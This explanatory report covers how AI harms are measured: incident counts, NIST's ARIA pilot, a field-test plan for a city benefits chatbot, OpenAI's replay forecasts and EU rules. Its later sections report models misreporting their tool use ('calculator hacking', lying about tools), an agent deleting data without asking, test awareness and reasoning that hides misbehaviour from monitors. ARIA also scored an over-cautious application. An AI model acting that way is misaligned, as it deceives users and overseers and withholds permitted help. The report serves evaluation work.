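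The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, added 101 entries between August and October 2025 and 148 between May and July 2026 (Daniel Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025 and 2026). Greater use of AI, more press interest or more work by the editors could each explain the increase.

Reporting is also uneven. Courts are unusually good at exposing false statements, because an opponent has a reason to look up every citation and a judge may write about the result. Someone at home who follows bad advice about a tax form might never find out it was wrong, and has nowhere obvious to report it. Invented citations are therefore probably over-represented among publicly known failures. Even the number of known court cases depends on who searches for them. The British government publishes no count, so journalists at *The Guardian* had to look for cases themselves and found at least 25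 in England and Wales in 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*.

The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 entries from across the UK, including suspected and disputed cases. Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, but he notes that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Finding that out would require knowing how many documents each group writes with AI.

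The cause of an incident can also be hard to find. Social Science Space (2026) analyzed court incidents up to December 2025 and found that most records didn't identify the model. Some named Grammarly, which many people use only to correct their writing. Without the model's name, a record can't show which product needs fixing or whether the user ignored a clear warning.

Providers could answer many of these questions. OpenAI can count conversations, measure their length and check which model version wrote each reply, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Lawsuits may make more of this information public. According to OpenAI, a California court has combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. Even full access to the logs would leave gaps, because a provider can see that a chatbot gave someone a false answer but usually not what the person did next.

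## How can a system be tested in its setting of use before release?

To find out how people act on a system's answers before release, testers can give them a task, let them use the system and record what they decide. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried part of this approach in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

### The ARIA pilot

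Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application covered at least one of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited someone's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to help plan a trip.

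These everyday tasks stand in for more serious risks. According to the test materials from NIST (2025), spoilers represent information that a system should keep to itself, such as personal data. Meal Planner represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder represents confident false statements. Using stand-ins keeps the testers safe, but an application that withholds spoilers may not protect medical records equally well.

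NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, each application received a fixed list of questions. The Meal Planner list has eight questions, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with mentions of a vegetarian, a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrail, the rule about what it may share and must withhold. In field testing, people used the application for its intended purpose until they felt they had the information they needed.

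NIST counts a guardrail violation when an application releases something forbidden or withholds something permitted, so a Meal Planner that refused to give anyone a recipe would fail.

### How NIST scored the conversations

Trained annotators read the conversations and first decided whether the application had violated its guardrail, as Amironesei explains in *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*. They also assessed the quality of the content, the course of the conversation, and the style and usefulness of the answers. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations.

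The guardrail question was often hard to answer. In one set of 964 judgments, annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and neither 334 times. NIST also reports a "calibrated" set, with 49 yes and 218 no. Calibration normally means bringing annotators' standards into line with each other. Counting only the yes and no answers, annotators found violations in 29% of the first set and 18% of the calibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that annotators' standards affect the results. Neither percentage is a failure rate in ordinary use, because both sets include conversations with red-teamers.

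Field testers rated the application from 1 to 7 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and said whether they trusted it. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the programme. Their answers give some indication of whether people act on what a system tells them, although a stated intention is weaker evidence than an action. Red-teamers reported how many attacks they tried and how many worked.

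### The Contextual Robustness Index

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined these results in its Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning higher risk. They calculated it for three of the applications, using annotations of 196 sessions and ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. The pilot version covers only the risk that an application doesn't reliably do what it is for.

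| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall index | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

An application's overall index is the highest of its scores for the model test, red-teaming and field testing, which are calculated from individual answers. In application C's model test, annotators' scores on five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. Red-teaming and field testing each have one score from annotators and one from the testers themselves. For C's field test, these were 3.56 and 2.03, which average 2.80. C's highest score was for the model test, so its overall index is 6.30.

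Taking the highest score stops a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad result in another. But it also means that C's field test did not affect its index, and could have done so only with a score above 6.30.

NIST summarised the field testers' ratings with medians (the middle value when the ratings are in order), so the index describes a typical experience better than a rare and serious error. If one tester in nineteen said that the application had suggested a recipe containing nuts despite an allergy, the median could stay the same.

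### Where the three kinds of test disagreed

Red-teaming gave the highest score for application A, field testing for B and model testing for C. A developer who ran only model tests would have thought B fairly sound and C poor, but C's field testers were mostly satisfied.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for C. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated questions badly, or the test questions may not resemble what people ask about meals. The first explanation has some support. Users can't report a wrong answer if they don't know the right one, and in the field test the testers scored C at only 2.03 for inaccuracy, while annotators scored it at 5.12 for out-of-date information.

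Application B seems to have been over-cautious, and may have avoided revealing spoilers partly by saying little. Field testers scored it 0.0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, and 1.67 for inaccuracy, but 5.00, the middle of the scale, for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying.

The pilot's scores for low-value information probably reflect the scoring method, or the small number of annotations in that category (65 in the whole pilot), more than they reflect the applications. All three applications scored exactly 4.69 in red-teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Such similar scores are unlikely for three applications that do different jobs.

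NIST warns against comparing the three columns, because each application had a different task and the index has no margin of error yet. Greenberg and colleagues add that C's high scores in model testing came from small samples. Nobody checked whether testers cooked the meals, and the index leaves out their answers about whether they would cook them. Even if none of 19 testers had come to harm, the rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 15%.

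The team also chose which questions would count towards the index after the testing. NIST intends to choose them while designing the next evaluation, so that annotators and testers answer matching questions. It also plans to measure uncertainty and may give some questions more weight. The programme does not certify products. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to how much risk they accept.

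In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation for organisations that want to evaluate an application. In August it had released a broader draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one test for everyone.

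### FRAME and larger panels

Schwartz and Waters propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, to observe thousands of people. They divide evidence about AI into three layers. Benchmarks and automated attacks provide abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots, audits and incident reports provide contextual knowledge of what happened in one place. Following many places over time provides systematic knowledge.

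A workplace study illustrates these layers of evaluation. Benchmark scores might lead a company to expect that AI will save its staff time. Researchers who observed one workplace, however, found that people juggled more tasks at once and that their work became more intense and fragmented. Learning whether that is typical would require similar observations in many workplaces.

FRAME's first component is a "testing sandbox", where panels of remote participants do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The software records whether they use the AI, override its recommendations or go back to their old way of working. Participants also describe what they did and where they became confused. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same tasks, and people and a language model sort all the results using the same scoring guide. Comparing the scripted sessions with the participants' sessions would measure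 how far scripted tests differ from real use. This matters because simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people would do in the UK medical trial.

The second component, a "metrics hub", would turn these records into regular indicators for organisations considering an AI system. The indicators fall into six groups and include how much rework a system causes, how well it works for people who use assistive technology, and whether people defer to it more over time.

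Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's infrastructure as under development and say it will publish its indicators, so nobody can yet judge whether those indicators predict harm. The organisations that pay for an evaluation would also help design its tasks, so a vendor could favour tasks that suit its product. Participants' own reports, like ARIA's questionnaires, can't capture errors that the participants never noticed.

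### A benchmark for one field of work

Reva Schwartz was also the first author of ARIA's evaluation plan and of *Reality Check*, the 2025 paper that calls for a new evaluation system to understand AI's real-world effects, so the three projects' agreement is not independent support for field testing. Stronger evidence comes from trials such as the UK medical one, in which models did well on their own but people using them did badly.

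The main alternative is a repeatable benchmark for one field of work. For example, a benefits office could ask its caseworkers to write 500 questions about its rules and agree on the answers. It could then run them all overnight whenever the system changes, and an outsider with the same questions could check the result. Unlike general benchmarks, this one would cover what the office's clients need to know.

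Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective, change quickly or involve a person. By that standard, automated benchmarks are better suited to testing answers about benefit rates and deadlines, at least until the rules change, than advice to a family whose income varies from week to week.

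A high score on 500 questions may also fail to carry over to other questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes another NIST publication that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and recommends statistical models for estimating the second. But if all the questions are clear and complete, no statistical model can show what happens when a client forgets to mention a second job.

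If a field test's results get worse from one year to the next, the cause could be the model, the interface or a different group of participants. An office that also has a benchmark could rerun it to see whether the model's answers have changed.

### A test plan for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about its rent allowance. The team first considers who will use it and the worst that could happen to them. Many will be tenants on low pay who read the answers on a phone. Others will have limited English or be asking for an elderly parent. A wrong answer might lead someone who qualifies never to apply. It might also cause someone to miss the 30-day limit for an appeal and lose their home, or to fail to report a new job and end up owing the city money.

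The team defines a serious error as any decision by the user, rather than any statement by the chatbot, that would cost the household at least a month's allowance or cause a legal deadline to be missed.

Staff write test cases from last year's calls and emails. They remove personal details but don't correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing facts. They pick most cases at random so that the mix matches real demand. They also prepare a separate set about appeals and evictions and report its results separately. Three caseworkers agree on the right action for each case before anyone sees the chatbot's answer.

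The participants are people who have claimed benefits before. Each one gets the papers of an invented household, such as a payslip and a letter from the landlord, and works out what to do by asking the chatbot questions in their own words. They then fill in a practice form. The team randomly assigns other participants to do the same tasks with the city's existing website and telephone line.

For every task, the team records both the advice and the decision. Here are some invented results for 1,000 tasks:

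| | No serious error by the user | Serious error by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's advice was right | 944 | 6 |
| Chatbot's advice was wrong | 41 | 9 |

Testing the answers alone would give an error rate of 5%, but only 1.5% of the tasks ended in a serious error. Of the 50 wrong answers, 41 led to no serious error, because users noticed the mistake or it made little difference. But 6 of the 15 serious errors followed correct advice. A more accurate model wouldn't have prevented those six, but plainer wording or a reminder about the deadline might have.

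The city should choose its release threshold before it sees any results. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, teams state in advance what counts as success, including how uncertain the estimates may be. Suppose the city estimates from its records that 2% of clients make a serious error with the existing service. It could decide to release the chatbot only if the test gives 95% confidence that the chatbot's rate is below 2%. If the service handles 50,000 enquiries a year, even a 1% rate would mean 500 households with a serious problem, so the city would need to defend the threshold by comparing the chatbot with the existing service.

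Parts of the US government plan to test AI in their own settings. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models, will get help from NIST with hands-on testing "within real federal workflows". The partners also plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

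### How many tasks the test needs

If the team expects a serious error in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one in n tasks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% at 299 tasks. A test of this size would probably turn up an example to study, but it would not estimate the rate at all precisely. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point either way takes

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520 tasks

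The release decision needs a different calculation, because the city wants to reject a chatbot with a 2% rate but accept one with a 1% rate. A run of 149 tasks without a serious error would be enough to rule out a rate of 2%, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. But a chatbot with a rate of 1% would manage such a run only 22% of the time. A longer test with a small allowance for errors is much fairer to it:

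| Tasks | Serious errors allowed | Chance that a 2% chatbot passes | Chance that a 1% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4% | 98% |

With 1,000 tasks, the chatbot in the invented results would fail, because its users made 15 serious errors.

These figures assume that every task is independent, but someone who misreads one answer may well misread the next. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by

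1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If each person does four tasks and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so the city needs 1,300 tasks and 325 people. The same correction applies to test cases, because some are harder than others. If 20 people try each case and the correlation is again 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. It is therefore better to use many cases, with a few people on each, than to have hundreds of people work through the same ten.

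A direct comparison with the existing service needs more people. The city would need about 2,300 tasks in each group, before any correction, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2%. A comparison group of 1,000 tasks would still let the city check the assumed 2% to within about 0.9 percentage points.

Much smaller tests are fairly common. NORC, a research organisation, had staff from outside the project test its THIA system with 28 prompts on safety, suitability for different audiences and reliability. Some were non-technical staff who acted as ordinary users. A test this small can find faults worth fixing, but even if every answer had been good, a true failure rate of 10% would still have been plausible.

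Ruling out the rarest disasters by testing would take too many tasks to be practical. Suppose the chatbot could look up claims, and might reveal a tenant's new address to a violent former partner once in 10,000 conversations. To rule out that rate, the city would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The city would do better not to give the chatbot access to addresses.

### Objections to testing with people

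Cost is the most common objection to such tests, but it is partly mistaken because paying participants is fairly cheap. If four tasks take an hour and participants earn $20 an hour, 325 people cost $6,500. The UK medical trial paid its 1,298 participants less than £3,000 in total. Most of the expense is the time of specialists who write the cases, agree on the answers and read the transcripts. The Penda trial in Kenya needed 108 physicians to rate its records. A city could afford this for a chatbot that affects people's rent, but it probably isn't worth the expense for one that gives swimming pool opening hours.

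A harder problem is that the vendor might replace the model before the city has finished its analysis, so the results would describe a system no longer in use. The city can ask for a contract that fixes the version, and rerun its automated tests when the version changes. It could also repeat the trial on a smaller scale. With 300 tasks, a rise in serious errors from 1% to 5% would be easy to notice, because the expected number would go from 3 to 15, but a rise from 1% to 1.5% would be hard to notice.

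Results from different field tests are also hard to compare, as NIST's warning about its own index shows. A buyer choosing between two products can avoid most of this difficulty by randomly assigning people from the same pool to one product or the other and giving them the same tasks. Comparing tests by different organisations is harder. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials of AI. The remedies they found include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation software with numbered versions, so that another team can repeat a trial under the same conditions. Official guidance is still in draft. In November 2026 NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "uplift" means the extra ability people gain from using AI.

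Testing whether people follow harmful advice raises an ethical objection, because it exposes them to that advice. Using invented households removes most of the danger, since nobody loses their home over a wrong decision on a practice form. Participants might still remember a false rule and apply it to their own claim, so the team should correct every wrong answer before participants leave. Invented cases also make the test less realistic, because nobody feels the stress of a real eviction notice. The city could partly address this with a limited trial in which a caseworker reads each answer before a real client does. Skipping the test would leave the risk in place, because real tenants would then be the first to receive the bad advice.

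### Tests that can remain automated

The city can automate many of its tests. A program can check whether the chatbot gives the current rates and deadlines, links to the right form and offers an interpreter when someone writes in another language. It can also send thousands of attacks, measure needless refusals, and word the same question fifty ways to count how often the advice changes. Staff should still check a sample of the program's judgments by hand.

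These automated tests can run after every change, however small. The trial with people needs repeating when a change could affect what users type or how they act on the answer, such as a new model, a different layout or an extension to a new group of clients. After each trial, staff can make the automated tests more realistic by adding the questions participants typed, including those that left out the second job.

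## How can safety be measured after release, and what do the rules require?

Once people are using a system, its operator can see what they ask. From records of use, the operator can estimate two parts of the formula for expected harm, which are how many answers fall into each kind of use (N) and how often those answers are wrong (e). It is harder to find out whether anyone acted on a wrong answer (a) and whether serious harm followed (h), because most of that happens outside the conversation.

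### Grading a sample of real conversations

The simplest method is to sample conversations at random, have people or a judge model grade the replies, and report the share of replies with a fault. The sample has to be random because complaints cover only the errors that users notice.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results of this kind for four models that have since been replaced:

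| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last model made about 7.5 claims per response. If 4.5% of them were wrong independently, about 29% of responses would contain an error. Only 4.8% of responses contained a major error, so most errors were probably minor or clustered in the same responses. These rates are far below those on HalluHard, whose questions are much harder.

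OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead tests the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It records whether Astra makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also favor Astra, because the conversations were selected for errors that earlier models made. The test is a good way to check whether known errors persist, but it can't show how often users encounter errors.

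Rare faults need a mixed sample. Suppose a system has a million conversations a month and a program marks 10,000 of them as risky. Staff read 1,000 of the marked conversations and find 50 with a serious fault (5%). They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one (0.1%). The overall rate has to weight each group by its share of use:

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%

The estimate is about 1,500 faulty conversations a month. Two-thirds of it comes from a single faulty conversation found among the unmarked ones, and the 95% interval for that group alone means the total could be anywhere from about 500 to 6,000. Reading more unmarked conversations would narrow this range far more than reading more marked ones.

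Privacy limits who can read the conversations and which ones they can use. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups that include enough different users. This helps a company learn what people use its model for, including uses it hadn't expected, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers were right.

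### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Past conversations can also help a developer forecast how an unreleased model will behave. OpenAI researchers described this in December 2025 as "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report on a later version, which they tested with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It has five steps:

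1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps the conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A judge model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rate is the forecast.
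5. After release, the same judge grades real replies, so the researchers can see how far off the forecast was.

These replays are hard for models to distinguish from real use, which reduces the problem of models behaving better when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For the standard tests the researchers tried, the figure was at least 98.9%.

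The replay would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". They ran the check after the fact, so it is only limited evidence that the audit would catch the next new fault.

### How good were the forecasts?

The main trial was GPT-5.4, for which the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Here are five of them, as cases per 100,000 replies:

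| | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The other three predicted that the behaviour would become less common, but it became more common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, much smaller than the errors in these three forecasts. The row for fabricated facts isn't comparable with the error rates in the previous table, because the judge reads the model's reasoning when it looks for them.

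A forecast is worth making only if it is more accurate than a simpler one. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would be more accurate than this. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate overall.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay was closer than an assumption of no change for eight of them. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and assuming no change is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 kinds.

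The replay looks better when compared with the tests OpenAI already used, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content such as hate or sexual material, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for the older tests. When small changes are included, the replay was correct for 20 of 27 changes and the older tests for 16.

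Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfect copy of the live product would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, and they say they have since fixed the likely main cause. If so, later forecasts should be more accurate.

The judge's errors could be harder to fix. If it wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless replies, that adds 20 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for violent wrongdoing. The same judge grades both the replay and the real replies, so any mistakes it makes in both will make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

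OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare disasters. The method replays one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model over an hour of conversation.

A business that builds on OpenAI's models can't assume the published rates apply to its own product, because the study left out API and Enterprise traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improvement. But the business could run its own replay. For example, a city with a benefits chatbot could keep last month's questions, with names and addresses removed, and run them through the new version whenever its vendor changes the model.

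### Replays for agents

Agents are harder to replay because they act on systems that change. An unreleased model can't safely repeat past tasks on live systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks this way. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

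The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. For this to explain all of the improvement, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol (34/73 ≈ 0.47). That seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says are usually obvious without the reasoning, but more plausible for subtle deception.

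Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The replay was evidently less convincing than the one for ordinary chat. When the researchers excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

### Releasing to a small group first

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a few users, compares their results with everyone else's, and widens access only if nothing has gone wrong. The first users should be a random sample of the people who will eventually use the system. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the users rather than the new version. The operator should also decide beforehand what would halt the release.

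Developers often start with their own staff. OpenAI restricted Astra's use as a coding agent inside the company before making it more widely available there. Staff are easier to monitor than customers, but what engineers at an AI company type is a poor guide to what other users, such as worried parents, will type. Early faults are still useful. OpenAI reports that after it paused its long-running agent and built tests from the incidents, better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

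A small release will reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. In 10,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 will almost certainly appear, while one that occurs once in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing. A trial that lasts only a few days can also miss dependence on a chatbot, whatever the trial's size, because dependence may take weeks to develop.

### What users did next

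To learn whether people acted on an answer, an operator has to ask them or look at other records. The operator can contact a random sample of users who have agreed to follow-up about a week later and ask what they decided and how it turned out. But many won't reply, as happened in the Penda trial in Kenya.

Missing replies can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users answer and 8 of them (2%) report a serious problem. If the other 600 had problems at the same rate, the total would be 20. If their rate was three times as high, perhaps because people who have lost their homes are hard to reach, the total would be 44.

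Some operators already hold better evidence. The city has records of who missed an appeal deadline, so it does not have to rely on what those people remember of the chatbot. It could offer the chatbot to a random tenth of the visitors to its benefits page and compare their missed deadlines with those of the other visitors. This would measure the final harm directly, without grading any answers. The city would have to link chatbot use to benefit records, which many tenants might reasonably object to, so it would need a legal basis and strict limits on access.

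A single incident report can reveal a serious fault that sampling missed. A useful reporting system gives users an obvious place to report harm, saves the conversation and the model version, assigns someone to find the cause, and adds the case to the tests for the next release. The number of reports still doesn't show how often harm occurs, for the same reasons as with the court cases.

### Who can check a provider's figures?

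OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the judge's instructions and graded its own models in all the results above. Its researchers did put their GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry, which is a real safeguard. According to the registry, they filed forecasts before the release, then improved the method and filed the final forecasts after the release, on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The researchers also disclosed an error in their calculation of the older tests' predictions. Correcting it reduced the number of categories in which the replay gave the better estimate from eight to six, out of nine.

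An outsider can check those dates but not the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried as a substitute WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. They had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with private ChatGPT data.

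The old conversations worked surprisingly well. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat, against 1.75 times with recent private data. For agent-related misbehaviour, however, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest, unsurprisingly, since most of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages. Researchers could use WildChat to compare chatbots from different companies. For agents, they would need newer public data that includes tool use.

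Outside evaluators sometimes get direct access to a model before release, but seldom for long. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

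### What the law requires

Most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few places have begun to require some practices by law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than most such laws. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy level, and the measure used, in the instructions. Article 9 requires the system to be tested against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Under Article 73, the provider must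 report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died.

Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing, its term for something close to red-teaming, for a different group, general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025, their developers have had to carry out and document these tests and report serious incidents.

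Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, these duties wouldn't apply to many of the systems in the earlier examples. A chatbot that assesses a tenant's claim for rent allowance would be high-risk, but one that only explains the rules probably isn't, even though a mistake by either could cost the tenant the same amount of money.

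The Act lets many providers assess their own high-risk systems. By contrast, a narrower New York City law, Local Law 144, has since 2023 barred employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't measure whether the people selected could do the job, so a tool that picked candidates at random would pass.

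### Do regulators rely too much on accuracy?

In *Beyond Accuracy: Rethinking Hallucination and Regulatory Response in Generative AI*, the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that European regulators treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination. They cite guidance from data-protection authorities in the UK, Belgium and Sweden, and from EU bodies. They object partly because many bad answers contain no checkable error. An answer can flatter the user, oversimplify a hard subject, or make a disputed view look like a consensus.

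Li, Yi and Chen also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users trust a more accurate system, sometimes more than they should, and stop checking its answers. In the formula for expected harm, the error rate e falls, but a, the chance that someone acts on an error, rises. If errors fall from 5% of answers to 2%, expected harm increases only if people become more than 2.5 times as likely to act on each error. That could happen when a company stops having staff read the answers. The argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. They also say that developers should keep improving accuracy.

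A regulator could reply that accuracy has the advantage of being enforceable. An inspector can rerun a test, compare the result with the figure in the instructions and fine the provider if that figure was false. Nobody has a comparable test for the "diversity and heterogeneity of viewpoints". Accuracy rules also help individuals. Li, Yi and Chen mention a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered his children. European data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so he has grounds to complain even if the model is right about almost everyone else.

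The guidance is also broader than the criticism suggests. The critics themselves say that the Swedish authority's accuracy measures include confidence thresholds and human review, and human review checks whether people act on errors.

The reply is persuasive about false statements only if the rules specify how the number is measured. The same answers can give very different hallucination rates, depending on the denominator. A provider that could choose both the denominator and the questions could report almost any accuracy it liked without lying. A regulator could also require counts of several harms that an accuracy score misses, including omitted warnings, needless refusals and agreement with a user's clear mistake.

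### Readiness as a separate decision

A model can score well on all of these tests while the organisation that uses it has nobody in charge of it. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes that companies treat readiness for release as a decision of its own, with capability as one piece of evidence. His ProofAgent Index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four things: how it behaves in tests (E), the quality of its instructions, documents and tools (Q), evidence that it meets the relevant rules (C), and the organisation's control over it (G), such as a named owner, monitoring and a way to switch back. With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean:

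index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A weak score lowers the index more than it would lower an ordinary average. An agent with scores of 95, 90, 85 and 20 has an average of 72.5 but an index of about 62. If the organisation required 70, the agent would pass on the average but fail on the index.

Some faults shouldn't be offset by good scores elsewhere. Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure, a prohibited use or missing evidence of compliance. Any one of these keeps the index below the threshold for release, whatever the other scores are. Missing evidence thus counts against the agent, whereas a test nobody ran is usually just left out of the results.

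There is little evidence for the index. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which shares its name with the index and the software that calculates it. He tested whether agents with lower scores failed more often on unseen healthcare and finance tests from the same software. He didn't follow agents in real use to see whether a high score meant less harm. Two of the four scores also depend heavily on documents, and a company can write an excellent incident plan without following it.

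An organisation can adopt the hard blocks without the formula. For example, the city might refuse to launch its chatbot until a named person can switch it off at any hour and staff have practised doing so. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o. Accuracy scores don't measure this kind of delay, but the longer it lasts, the more people receive bad answers after someone notices the fault.
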